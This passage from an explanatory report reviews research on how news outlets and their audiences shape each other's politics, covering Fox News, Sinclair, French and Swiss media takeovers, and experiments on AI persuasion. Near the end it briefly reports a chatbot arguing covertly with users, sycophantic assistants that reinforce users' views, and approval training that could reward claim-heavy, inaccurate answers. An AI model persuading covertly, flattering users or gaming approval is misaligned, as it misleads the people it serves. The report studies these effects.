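Stronger evidence comes from a natural experiment that shifted readers' politics. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2022) studies the spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel that launched in 1996. People watch a channel more when its number in the cable line-up is low, and Fox's number varied from place to place for largely arbitrary reasons. Lowering Fox's number by 11 positions added about 23 minutes of viewing a month per household.

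The researchers measured the slant of 718 local newspapers by the share of their articles that sounded more like Republican than Democratic speeches in Congress. Between 2005 and 2008, one standard deviation more Fox viewing moved a newspaper about half a standard deviation to the right, or roughly 3.5 more Republican-sounding articles in every hundred.

The timing suggests that newspapers were responding to a gradual change in their communities. Fox's channel number had no relationship with slant in 1995 and 1996, so the places with low numbers didn't already have more conservative newspapers. There was no clear effect between 1997 and 2004. A clear effect appeared only in 2005–2008, after Fox's influence on voting had grown, and it remained when Widmer and colleagues looked only at newspapers they had also observed in 2001–2004. Newspapers also tended to move further in counties where Fox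 had a larger estimated effect on votes.

Newspapers copying Fox can't explain most of the shift, because Widmer and colleagues found a similar shift in stories about local matters such as schools and hospitals, which Fox doesn't cover. But Fox may also have persuaded reporters, editors and owners. They can't fully separate this from pressure by readers, although they think readers are the more likely explanation.

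The shift was also about twice as large as Gentzkow and Shapiro's results would predict from Fox's effect on votes. One possible reason is that the newspapers that responded to Fox had unusually persuadable readers or less partisan owners. Another is that Gentzkow and Shapiro observed newspapers and readers that had long influenced each other, whereas Fox's expansion was sudden.

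## Do cable news channels lead their viewers?

Fox News appears to have led some of its viewers to vote Republican. Economists have found this effect using two methods, but they disagree about its size and have found no clear effect for the liberal channel MSNBC. Fox was also well to the right of the position that would have drawn the most viewers, so the pursuit of ratings alone can't explain its slant.

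### Towns with and without Fox News

In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Republicans may have sought out the channel, or the channel may have turned some viewers into Republicans.

DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used the channel's uneven spread to separate these explanations. Local cable systems had room for a limited number of channels, and Fox had to negotiate with each cable company. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, carried Fox in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in only 7.5%. So neighbouring towns received Fox in different years for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

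The study covered 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox than in similar towns that didn't. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that this amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election. The Republican share also rose by 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox did not cover. The channel therefore seems to have shifted people's general politics and not just their opinion of George W. Bush.

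These figures are small partly because few people watched Fox in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of non-Republican viewers whom Fox convinced to vote Republican. The rate was 3% to 8% when they counted anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer, and 11% to 28% when they counted only people who watched for at least one full half-hour.

Fox also raised turnout, especially in Democratic districts. Some of these votes therefore probably came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than from people who changed their minds.

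Viewers who know that a channel is slanted should discount what they hear on it. If Fox persuaded people only because they were still learning about its slant, its effect should have faded as they found out. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in the effect between 2000 and 2004, which fits better with the explanation that viewers never discount enough. Users of a sycophantic assistant make a similar mistake when they treat its examples as independent evidence.

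### Errors in the list of towns

DellaVigna and Kaplan took their list of Fox towns from an industry directory that updated only 22% of its entries between 1999 and 2000. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked the list against records from Nielsen, which measures television audiences. About 40% of the towns the original study had counted as lacking Fox on cable had it, and about 25% had received it by 1998. The directory listed Minneapolis, for example, as having no Fox in November 2000, although the city had carried the channel since 1999. Martin and Yurukoglu found old newspaper listings for 45 of the places where the two sources disagreed, and Nielsen's records were right for 42 of them.

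They then repeated the analysis with Nielsen's records, using the 8,013 towns they could match. The table gives the estimated effect of having Fox on the Republican share of the vote, in percentage points.

| Towns compared within the same | Original estimate, 1996–2000 | Corrected estimate, 1996–2000 | Corrected check, 1992–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
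| County | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The corrected effect is therefore 0.26 to 0.36 points, and the lower figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It is odd that the estimates fell, because random errors in such a list usually make an effect look smaller. Martin and Yurukoglu suggest that the towns in the directory had received Fox for longer, which would matter if its influence builds up over time. They couldn't test this because Nielsen's records go back only to 1998.

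The last column is a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Fox launched a month before the 1996 election, so it can hardly have affected how votes changed between 1992 and 1996. But within congressional districts, the towns that later had Fox had already moved 0.28 points further toward the Republicans than the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs up to 0.70, so some of these towns may have been moving right anyway. The comparison within counties passes the placebo test but gives a weaker estimate of Fox's effect, so the corrected evidence from towns is suggestive at best.

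### Channel numbers as an instrument

Comparing places with and without Fox also stops working once almost every place has it, and by 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers had it. Martin and Yurukoglu therefore used Fox's channel number in the local line-up as an instrument for how much people watched it. Widmer and colleagues later used the same variation in channel numbers to study local newspapers.

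The most popular channels generally have low numbers. A viewer who finishes a programme on one of them and flips upward will reach channel 25 long before channel 65. Across 34 cable channels of all kinds, viewing fell almost in a straight line as the channel number rose.

Fox's channel number depended largely on timing. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, and in the mid-1990s many channels were launching while companies were upgrading from analogue to digital equipment at different times. Once a channel had a number, the company usually kept it to avoid confusing customers. So if a system signed with Fox slightly later, Fox could have a higher number there for years.

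The instrument would fail if cable companies had given Fox low numbers where people already liked it. Martin and Yurukoglu looked for this in several ways:

- They predicted each area's Fox viewing and Republican vote from its age, income, race and other characteristics. Areas with high predictions did not have lower Fox numbers, and if anything the numbers were slightly higher.
- Fox's number had no clear relationship with votes or political donations in 1996, before the channel could have had much influence.
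- Satellite subscribers see a national line-up, so the local cable number shouldn't affect them unless it reflects local tastes. It predicted how much cable subscribers watched Fox but not how much satellite subscribers in the same zip codes did.
- Fox's number on neighbouring cable systems did not predict an area's viewing or its vote in 2008.

None of these checks can rule out every hidden difference between places, but the satellite test is especially convincing because it compares people in the same neighbourhoods.

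Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation, about 17 positions, added roughly 2.5 minutes a week to average viewing of about 43 minutes. Among people who watched more for this reason, the extra 2.5 minutes raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by about 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.6. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only areas within the same county, the estimates were similar in size but too imprecise to rule out no effect. They could not detect an effect of MSNBC on votes.

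At the same rate, an extra hour a week would raise the Republican vote by about seven points. This is an extrapolation, because channel numbers rarely change average viewing by that much. The estimate also applies only to people whose viewing depends on something as trivial as a channel number. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect these people have weaker political attachments than most and are easier to persuade.

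### Viewers who choose a channel and then change

Martin and Yurukoglu studied what happens over several elections, using a model in which people choose channels partly for their politics and then shift toward the politics of the channels they watch. They measured each channel's slant from phrases in its transcripts, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for newspapers. This measure misses some kinds of slant, such as playing a clip of an opponent to mock them, so they also estimated how far apart the channels seem to viewers. On that scale, Fox was to the right of the median Republican voter in 2008, and MSNBC was slightly to the left of the median Democrat.

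The chance that someone watches a channel at all falls by

η × (distance between viewer and channel)²

where η is the strength of the taste for like-minded news. After a year of watching one channel, the viewer's position becomes

(old position + ρ × weekly hours × channel's position) / (1 + ρ × weekly hours)

plus a random shift from everything else in the person's life. The number ρ measures persuasion. With several channels, each one pulls in proportion to the time spent watching it.

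The researchers chose the values that made simulated people behave most like real ones, both in the channel-number analysis and in simple comparisons between viewers and non-viewers. The channel numbers mainly determine ρ. The researchers attribute the rest of the relationship between what people watch and how they vote to the taste for like-minded news. They estimate ρ at 0.052 and η at 0.025, so watching an hour a week for a year closes about 5% of the gap between a viewer and a channel. Five hours a week would close about 21%.

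Watching a channel moves viewers toward its politics, which makes them more likely to watch it again, but this added effect is small. For a viewer two units to the left of Fox, on a scale where Fox and MSNBC were 4.3 units apart in 2008, the political mismatch lowers the chance of watching Fox by 9.9 percentage points. After watching Fox for an hour a week for a year, the viewer has moved 0.1 units closer to it, and the mismatch lowers the chance by 8.9 points.

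In this loop, only the viewers need to change, first in their opinions and then in their choice of channel. The loop between an assistant and its users also requires the assistant to respond to the users. Martin and Yurukoglu measured each channel's slant from its transcripts and did not try to estimate how far that slant followed the audience.

The model also leaves out people who watch a hostile channel and move further from its views. It includes nothing that pulls people back toward the views they would have held without television, which is like setting k, the pull of outside influences, to zero in the two-equation model of an assistant and its users. In the cable news model, someone who watched an hour of Fox a week for eight years would close about a third of the gap between their views and the channel's, apart from random shifts, and would keep that new position after they stopped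 watching.

### Elections without Fox

Martin and Yurukoglu used the model to simulate elections in which cable systems had never carried Fox but satellite companies still did. They report the results in percentage points.

| | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the Republican vote share without Fox on cable | 0.46 | 3.59 | 6.34 |
| Effect of three more minutes of Fox a week on a centrist's chance of voting Republican | +0.42 | +0.53 | +1.00 |
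| The same for MSNBC | +0.09 | +0.35 | −0.57 |

The simulation's result for 2000 is reasonably close to the corrected estimate from towns, though the two aren't quite comparable because the simulation gives an average for the whole country and the town estimate applies only to towns that had Fox. Fox's effect then grew because its audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008 and the channel moved to the right. MSNBC adopted a liberal slant only around 2006, which is why its effect changes direction in 2008.

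The later figures depend much more on the model. In 2000 researchers could compare places with and without Fox, but by 2008 there was no large group of cable subscribers without it. The 6.34-point estimate comes from extrapolating a measured difference of a few minutes of viewing a week to the removal of a whole channel for a decade. It is reasonable evidence that Fox's influence grew, but the exact size of the increase is poorly established.

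Cable news was most persuasive to viewers who didn't already agree with it. In 2008, three extra minutes of Fox a week raised a typical Democrat's chance of voting Republican by 1.03 percentage points and a typical Republican's by 0.45. A channel can therefore lead only if people who disagree with it sometimes watch. Fox and MSNBC had politically similar audiences until about 2004, but by 2008 about three-quarters of Fox's simulated viewers voted Republican.

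### A small rise in polarisation

Martin and Yurukoglu also simulated the opinions of 10,000 people over ten years, with the channels fixed at their 2008 slants. The distribution of opinions began with one broad peak and gradually formed separate peaks on the left and right. An index of polarisation, which rises as people gather into distinct camps, increased by about 2.4%, from 0.2791 to 0.2857.

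This is small. The same index was typically about 0.446 for members of the House of Representatives, so the simulated public's index would have had to rise by nearly 60% to match theirs.

Polarisation among the real public also rose only slightly. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the index grew by about 0.0042 per decade between 1996 and 2014. Martin and Yurukoglu conclude that cable news can explain about two-thirds of this increase, although elsewhere they say it can explain all of it. Their simulated rise, 0.0066, is larger than the survey's, but the difference hardly matters because the survey trend is so imprecise that the true change could be zero.

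The pattern depended on people's taste for like-minded news. When the researchers removed it, people watched channels from both sides, fewer held extreme views, and opinion kept roughly a single peak. The index rose by only 0.0025. The whole population also moved to the right, because Fox was further from the centre than its rivals and liberals no longer avoided it.

Persuasion alone therefore mostly moved everyone in the same direction. People separated into camps when they could also choose whom to listen to. For this to happen, the channels also had to be more extreme than many of their viewers, like the mirroring assistants in the two-equation model.

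### The slant that would win the most viewers

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the average newspaper's slant was close to the one that would sell the most copies. Martin and Yurukoglu made a similar comparison for cable channels and found that Fox's slant was far from the one that would draw the most viewers.

All three channels would have maximised their ratings with a slant near the centre. Fox was far to the right of that throughout 2000–2008. By moving to the centre, it would have gained about 5 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008, when people actually watched it for roughly 60 minutes a week on average. Most of the gain would have come from people who weren't watching Fox at all.

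Fox's slant was close to the one that would have won the most votes for Republicans, and by 2008 it was slightly past that point. Moving further right would have driven away so many liberal viewers that the channel would have persuaded fewer people in total. CNN and MSNBC were far from the slant that would have won the most votes for Democrats.

Fox was further from the centre than we would expect if it had been following the whole potential audience for cable news, and it moved further away even as this lost it more potential viewers. That makes it a much better candidate than the average newspaper for an outlet that leads its audience.

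However, Martin and Yurukoglu warn that higher ratings do not always mean higher profits. Advertisers may pay more for a smaller audience if it is richer. Cable companies also pay channels a fee to carry them, and will probably pay more for a channel that offers something different. These fees provided 64% of Fox's revenue in 2015. The competing newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model took positions beyond their most extreme readers for much the same reason. Fox's owners may therefore have given up viewers without losing money, and Martin and Yurukoglu do not conclude that the owners sacrificed profits for Republican votes.

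The calculation also assumes that the other channels would have stayed where they were. If Fox had moved to the centre, CNN or MSNBC might have moved too, and another conservative channel might have taken Fox's place. Fox may also have been following the viewers it already had, who were increasingly Republican, instead of the larger audience it could have won. We would need to see how Fox responds to a change in its viewers' politics to tell these possibilities apart.

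An outlet's power to lead its viewers depends on its reach as well as its slant. Martin and Yurukoglu calculated how much each channel could have swung the 2008 vote by switching from the slant that most helped one party to the slant that most helped the other. CNN could have moved the vote by 18.6 points and Fox by 15.7, because CNN had wider appeal and better positions in the channel lineup. A single owner of all three channels could have moved it by 28.9 points. These are extreme cases in a model, but they suggest that a moderate outlet with a broad audience can have more unused influence than a partisan one.

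### Following attention and leading priorities

A channel can also influence politics through its choice of subjects, without changing which side anyone is on. In *The Business of the Culture War*, Noy and Rao (2026) sorted decades of television news and campaign advertisements into 88 topics. Politicians mostly advertised about jobs, healthcare and the economy. Cable news gave much more time to cultural issues such as crime, race, gender and immigration.

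To find out why, they used data from smart televisions and set-top boxes that recorded, second by second, which channel each household was watching. They compared people who tuned in to the same programme in the same time slot on different days, and adjusted for how long viewers usually stayed. If more people leave when the programme turns to taxes than when it turns to crime, the topic is a likely reason.

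Viewers stayed longer for cultural topics than for economic ones. During economic segments, fewer people switched to a rival news channel, but more switched to entertainment or turned the television off. The second effect was larger, so a channel could attract a bigger audience by covering cultural topics. This advantage was greatest when the broadcast networks weren't showing news and cable news was competing mainly with entertainment.

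Politicians have a different incentive. Winning over an opponent's supporter adds a vote and takes one from the other side, so it is worth twice as much as getting a non-voter to the polls. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The business of the culture war* (2025), giving news channels the same incentive would close 40% of the gap between the topics they cover and the topics politicians talk about.

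Some channels tracked these responses closely. In an interview for Grossmann's *How media incentives stoked the culture war* (2025), Rao said that Fox's producers and ratings analysts would go through the previous day's programme minute by minute to see what had made viewers arrive or leave. Like the heart reactions in Meta's experiment, this data showed what held people's interest or pleased them, but little directly about their opinions.

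Noy and Rao then tested whether cable news changed what people cared about, using channel numbers as Martin and Yurukoglu had. Where low channel numbers led people to watch more cable news, more of them told pollsters that the country's most important problem was a cultural issue. Candidates in those places also ran more ads about cultural issues. Fox had the larger effect, probably in part because more people watched it.

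Noy and Rao show that cultural topics hold viewers and that exposure makes people care more about those topics. Channels therefore followed viewers' attention and influenced their priorities. Mutual drift would also require the changed viewers to push the channels further in the same direction, which Noy and Rao don't show. The channels may have found a subject that always held people's attention.

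The size of cable news's effect on priorities is unsettled, though its direction is more certain. In the December 2025 Grossmann interview, Rao attributed about a third of the shift toward cultural issues since 1996 to cable news, both among voters and in politicians' advertisements. Slides from July 2026 give a rough estimate that removing Fox and MSNBC would undo 106% of the shift in voters' priorities between 2000 and 2022, and 93% of the shift in advertisements. The slightly different periods seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

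Tone has changed along with subject matter. *Selling anger* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) describes an analysis of captions from six cable news channels between 2012 and 2024, which found that the channels increasingly focused on criticising the opposing party. This fits a strategy of holding viewers' attention, but captions can't show whether viewers or channels started the trend.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

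The most direct way to test whether a channel leads its viewers is to change what they watch. For *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular Fox viewers and paid a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. Because the offer was randomized, they didn't need an instrumental variable.

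By the end of the month, the viewers who had received the offer differed from the others in what they knew and some of their opinions. For example, they were more likely to believe that other countries had handled Covid-19 better than the United States, and to support voting by mail. Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to the fact that each channel regularly leaves out news that is awkward for its own side. Most of these viewers were committed conservatives, so the experiment is evidence against the idea that channels can persuade only people with weak political loyalties.

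When the payments stopped, the viewers mostly went back to Fox, and a survey about two months later found that most of the changes had faded.

In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a viewer who returned to Fox would take years to drift back. If persuasion usually fades within months, less of it would carry over from one election to the next, and the steep growth in Fox's simulated effect between 2000 and 2008 would be less certain. A channel could still influence its regular viewers, because they renew their exposure every week. Their opinions would move part of the way toward the channel's and stay there for as long as they kept watching.

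## What happens to slant when owners or local audiences change?

An outlet's slant can change within months under a new owner, but it seems to take years to change as much in response to a shift in the local audience's politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that owners explained only about 4% of the differences in newspaper slant, yet some takeovers changed coverage far more than we might expect from that figure. The two results are compatible, largely because few outlets have owners who want to change the outlet's politics.

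Changes that begin with only the owner or only the audience help to separate their influence on slant. When the two-equation model is applied to an outlet instead of an assistant, a takeover changes d, the position the owner wants, and a shift in local opinion changes e, the position that outside influences push the audience toward. Suppose the audience accounts for three-quarters of the pull on the outlet (p = 0.75) and the outlet for a fifth of the pull on the audience (q = 0.2). The outlet then eventually moves 0.29 points for each one-point change in d and 0.71 points for each one-point change in e. If the audience accounts for only a quarter of the pull on the outlet, the outlet moves 0.79 points for d and 0.21 for e.

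### Local stations that Sinclair bought

The Sinclair Broadcast Group owns local television stations across the United States and has a reputation for conservative politics. It requires all of them to air certain centrally produced segments, many of which featured Boris Epshteyn, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Sinclair completed its purchase of the smaller Bonten Media Group on 1 September 2017. Ten of Bonten's stations, in seven markets, had their own news broadcasts.

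In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) compared the Bonten stations with others in the same markets before and after the purchase. A hurricane or a scandal in Washington should have affected coverage at both groups, so a change at the Bonten stations alone probably came from the new owner. The researchers sorted transcripts of weekday newscasts from June to December by topic. To measure slant, they compared the wording of national politics stories with that of members of Congress, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done for newspapers.

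| | Typical level | Change relative to rival stations | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on national politics | 12% | +2.9 points | +1.7 to +4.1 |
| Time on local politics | 12.6% | −1.4 points | −2.8 to 0 |
| Slant, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right) | Standard deviation 0.02 | +0.023 | +0.003 to +0.043 |
| Households watching a news programme | 25,000 | −700 | −2,200 to +800 |

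The shift in slant was about one standard deviation of the differences between stations, although the interval is wide. Before Sinclair bought them, the Bonten stations were about 0.012 to the left of their rivals. Afterwards, while serving the same towns, they were about 0.011 to the right, close to the gap of 0.010 between Sinclair's older stations and their own rivals.

Politics may not have been Sinclair's only motive. A national story costs little more to show in fifty markets than in one, but a story about a town council is useful only in that town. The Bonten stations increased their coverage of foreign policy and of scandals involving Trump by similar amounts. They did not increase crime coverage, although doing so might have helped conservatives; it would also have required local reporters. Martin and McCrain conclude that saving money explains at least part of the change.

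Viewers hardly reacted in the first few months. Martin and McCrain suspected that larger losses would come later, because Sinclair's older stations had about 7,400 fewer households per programme than their rivals, nearly 30% of a typical audience. In *Media Consolidation* (2024), Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues tested this with 216 acquisitions by three large owners, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray. They found no fall in viewing after Sinclair's purchases and could rule out an average loss of more than about 2.7%. Sinclair also tended to buy stations that already had somewhat lower ratings, so the 30% gap is poor evidence that its coverage drove viewers away.

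Mentions of local places fell by about 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by about 8% after Nexstar did, and showed no clear change under Gray. Martin and colleagues measured how local the news was, not its slant, but their results suggest that a large company doesn't have to standardise the news to make money from local stations.

### Owners and presenters in France

An owner needs journalists to put a new political line on the air. In *Political Bias in the Media*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025) studied how much this depends on the journalists' own preferences. They recorded who presented French television and radio shows between 2002 and 2020 and which guests appeared, then followed thousands of journalists who moved between outlets.

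Cagé and colleagues found that when presenters change channels, their choice of guests mostly follows the new channel. If a presenter who gave the radical right 10% of guests' airtime joins a channel where the usual share is 20%, and the presenter's share then rises to 20%, the channel is probably making the decision rather than the presenter. Outlet-level decisions accounted for three-quarters of the differences in political coverage, and journalists' personal preferences played only a minor role.

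However, an outlet's decisions may not reflect its owner's preferences, because managers may be choosing guests to please the audience. The businessman Vincent Bolloré's takeover of the Canal+ Group in 2015 shows the owner's influence more clearly. The group included the news channel CNews, which people often call France's Fox News, according to CEPR's *Preserving media pluralism*. In *Hosting Media Bias*, a 2022 version of the study, Cagé and colleagues report that radical-right guests' share of CNews's airtime roughly tripled between 2013–14 and 2019–20, rising nearly 15 percentage points from 7.4%.

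The University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions* adds that the far right's airtime doubled relative to other channels when the researchers counted people such as activists and commentators as well as politicians. French media regulators monitor politicians' speaking time but not these other guests'. A channel could therefore move to the right without much change in the figures regulators check.

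Many journalists left after the takeover, especially from channels that had been further to the left. Those who stayed largely adapted to the new line. Using salary data, Cagé and colleagues found that these changes cost Bolloré almost nothing, which they attribute to journalists' weak bargaining power in a struggling industry. Gentzkow and Shapiro had argued that a newspaper could afford to replace staff whose politics didn't suit its readers. The French evidence suggests that owners can redirect staff just as cheaply to suit themselves.

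Bolloré changed CNews's slant after taking it over, but that doesn't mean he gave up viewers to do so. Like Fox in the United States, the channel may have found an audience that other news channels weren't serving.

### A Swiss newspaper that lost readers

Owners affiliated with the conservative Swiss People's Party took over the Basler Zeitung, a leading regional newspaper in Switzerland, in 2010 and sold it to a nonpartisan media group in 2018. *Partisan Media Ownership, News Content, and Policy Preferences* (Couttenier, Hatte and colleagues, 2026) compared the paper with other German-language Swiss newspapers, using more than three million articles. Under the partisan owners, its coverage shifted toward the party's platform, especially before referendums, and its circulation fell by 28.8%. The losses were largest in places that had traditionally leaned left.

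The researchers then used 160 national referendums to test whether the newspaper influenced its remaining readers. In places with average readership before the takeover, the vote moved 0.34 percentage points toward the party's position. They estimate that the newspaper persuaded 14.6% of the readers who stayed and were open to persuasion. The effect on the whole electorate was small because many people never read the newspaper, stopped reading it or already agreed with the party.

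*Politicians, Newspapers, and Immigration Referendums*, a separate study of the same takeover, also found a shift to the right and a fall in circulation, but no evidence of a meaningful effect on immigration votes. An effect of a third of a point would be easy to miss in a smaller set of referendums. Sample size may not fully explain the disagreement, though, because immigration is one of the party's main issues, and Couttenier and colleagues found larger effects on votes closely tied to its platform.

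### A term that the Associated Press dropped

A change in wording can influence an audience even when the owner and the subject stay the same. In 2013 the Associated Press, which supplies stories to news outlets across the United States, banned the term "illegal immigrant" from its copy. Republicans prefer that term, while Democrats tend to say "undocumented immigrant", according to the American Economic Association's *Does slanted language affect public opinion?*

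*Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) uses the fact that some outlets had relied on the Associated Press much more than others. If one town's newspaper takes most of its immigration stories from the agency and a similar town's newspaper writes its own, the ban should change the wording mainly in the first town. If opinion about immigration then changes more there too, the new wording is a likely reason.

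Djourelova found that the change spread to outlets that used the agency's copy. People whose local media exposed them to the ban became significantly less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was stronger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, where people presumably had less firsthand experience of immigration.

Their views on other issues didn't change in the same way, which makes it less likely that places with many Associated Press stories were simply becoming more liberal. It also suggests that the change in wording didn't alter people's whole political outlook. An assistant that regularly used one side's term could likewise influence users on one issue without saying anything false, and a survey of their general politics might miss it.

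Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of newspapers in 2005 excluded Associated Press stories because they wanted to measure how newspapers slanted their own reporting. The study therefore could not capture the slant that readers encounter in AP stories, which come from a supplier that doesn't depend on the politics of their town.

### From Fox viewers to local newspapers

The spread of Fox News, by contrast, changed the audience first. Where low channel numbers led people to watch more Fox News, local newspapers moved to the right several years later. Widmer and colleagues think this happened mainly because local political preferences had changed.

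By one measure, 48% of Fox's transcripts sounded more like Republican than Democratic speeches in Congress, compared with 34% of MSNBC's. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fox viewing moved a newspaper about a quarter of the distance between the two channels on that measure.

The estimated shift of about half a standard deviation has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.16 to 0.82. When Widmer and colleagues averaged articles' scores instead of counting the Republican-sounding ones, the estimate fell to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. It rose to 0.41 and became significant when they also adjusted for newspapers' general writing style. Earlier studies of Fox and newspapers imply a shift of 0.24, which is smaller than the main estimate but inside its interval, so the gap may be due to chance.

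Newspapers might also have moved right to win back readers lost to Fox. The researchers found no effect of Fox on newspapers' circulation, which counts against this explanation, though they describe their evidence on competition as limited.

This is the closest the research on news media comes to a complete loop, because one outlet led an audience and other outlets then followed it. With an assistant, the same system would both lead and follow. To complete the loop in the media case, the newspapers' new slant would have to move readers further to the right, or the changed audience would have to push Fox further. Widmer and colleagues leave the first open and did not test the second.

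Djourelova's results make it plausible that the newspapers influenced their readers in turn, perhaps especially on local matters, which Fox doesn't cover. The extra effect could still be modest. If readers account for half of the pull on a newspaper and the newspaper for a fifth of the pull on readers, then in the two-equation model the loop would enlarge Fox's original push on readers by only about 11%.

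An earlier draft of the study, released by Widmer and colleagues in March 2023, covered only 2005–2008 and measured how much newspapers sounded like Fox rather than CNN or MSNBC. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative Fox viewing made a newspaper 0.31 standard deviations more similar to Fox. Since the February 2025 version, Widmer and colleagues have compared newspapers with speeches in Congress and used data going back to 1995. The new measure is better evidence of a political shift, because a newspaper could come to resemble Fox just by copying its style or choice of stories. With the longer period, they could also see that newspapers had changed only gradually.

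The 2023 draft also reported that newspapers with a history of endorsing Republicans became more like Fox, while those that had endorsed Democrats became more like CNN and MSNBC. If so, each newspaper may have followed its own readers as the papers' audiences moved apart, which is closer to mirroring than to Fox simply moving all local news to the right. The main text of the later version doesn't repeat this finding, so it is weaker evidence than the average shift to the right.

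### Why owners seemed to matter so little in 2005

Gentzkow and Shapiro asked how much of the variation among all newspapers owners explained. Takeover studies ask how far one owner moved one outlet or group of outlets. An owner can have a large effect on its own outlets and still explain little of the overall variation. For a single distinctive owner,

share of variation explained = s(1 − s) × (gap / standard deviation)²

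where s is the share of outlets it owns and the gap is the difference in average slant between its outlets and everyone else's. Sinclair owned 99 of the 743 stations that Martin and McCrain studied, or 13%. Its stations were 0.012 further right on average, and the standard deviation was about 0.02. Sinclair's ownership therefore accounted for only about 4% of the variation in slant (0.13 × 0.87 × 0.6²), even though the stations it bought in 2017 moved by a whole standard deviation. The 4% is approximate because the inputs are rounded.

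The owner's motives also matter. A chain run only for profit has a reason to let each newspaper suit its town, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's figure averages over many such owners. Bolloré and the Basler Zeitung's owners had clear political sympathies, while Sinclair had both political leanings and a financial reason to share content. Researchers tend to study takeovers that attracted attention, so these cases probably exaggerate what happens when an ordinary owner buys an outlet. Averages are a poor guide to takeovers like these, and would be an equally poor guide to an AI company whose owner ordered changes to its assistant.

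Competition may explain why slant lost the Swiss newspaper more of its audience than it lost Sinclair's stations. A dominant local newspaper already has many readers on both sides, so moving to the right can drive away those on the left without attracting many new ones. A television station usually has several local rivals and can replace the viewers it loses with conservatives from those rivals. Martin and McCrain had only total audience figures, so they couldn't check whether this happened. They think most viewers stayed, partly because local news also offers weather, sport and crime. If they are right, station owners' greater freedom comes more from viewers' loyalty or inattention than from competition.

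Outlets with national audiences also have more choice about which audience to serve. A newspaper in a small city can't easily find new readers elsewhere, but a national channel can succeed with a small, like-minded audience drawn from the whole country. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded newspapers without a clear local market from their main analysis, so it covered the outlets whose owners were most likely to be limited by their readers' politics.

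The timing of a study also matters. The Sinclair study followed the Bonten stations for only four months after the purchase, too short to show whether viewers would eventually get them to change back. Many of the newspapers in the 2005 comparison had probably had years to adjust to their towns, and owners who had driven readers away might already have changed the slant or sold. In Basel, the partisan owners kept the newspaper for eight years. A survey of Swiss newspapers in 2019 would have found it under nonpartisan owners and might have missed the earlier owners' influence entirely.

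## How far do assistants move the people who use them?

A single conversation with an assistant that researchers have instructed to persuade can shift political opinion by more than ten percentage points. In another study, a chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use, and opinion shifted by about one point. Most assistants agree with their users more than they argue with them, and in some experiments this agreement made people more certain they were right. But in an experiment covering 30 decisions, an agreeable assistant drew people with opposite leanings closer together.

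The same conversation can affect a user's views in several ways. Suppose a tenant who leans toward rent limits asks whether they work. An assistant with a slant against rent limits may persuade the tenant to oppose them, while one that agrees and adds reasons may reinforce the tenant's view. Even an agreeable assistant may mention that some landlords stop building, and if this is new to the tenant, it may weaken their support. Persuasion moves users toward the assistant's position, reinforcement pushes users with opposing views further apart, and information can bring them closer together.

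### Assistants against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence of persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

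The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information. To help the human experts compete, they offered prizes of up to £1,000 and gave the debaters a say in choosing the issues and paid time to research them. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
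| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Much of the models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences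 in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If users rate answers by how much they feel they learned, approval training could reward an assistant for making many claims, whether or not they are accurate.

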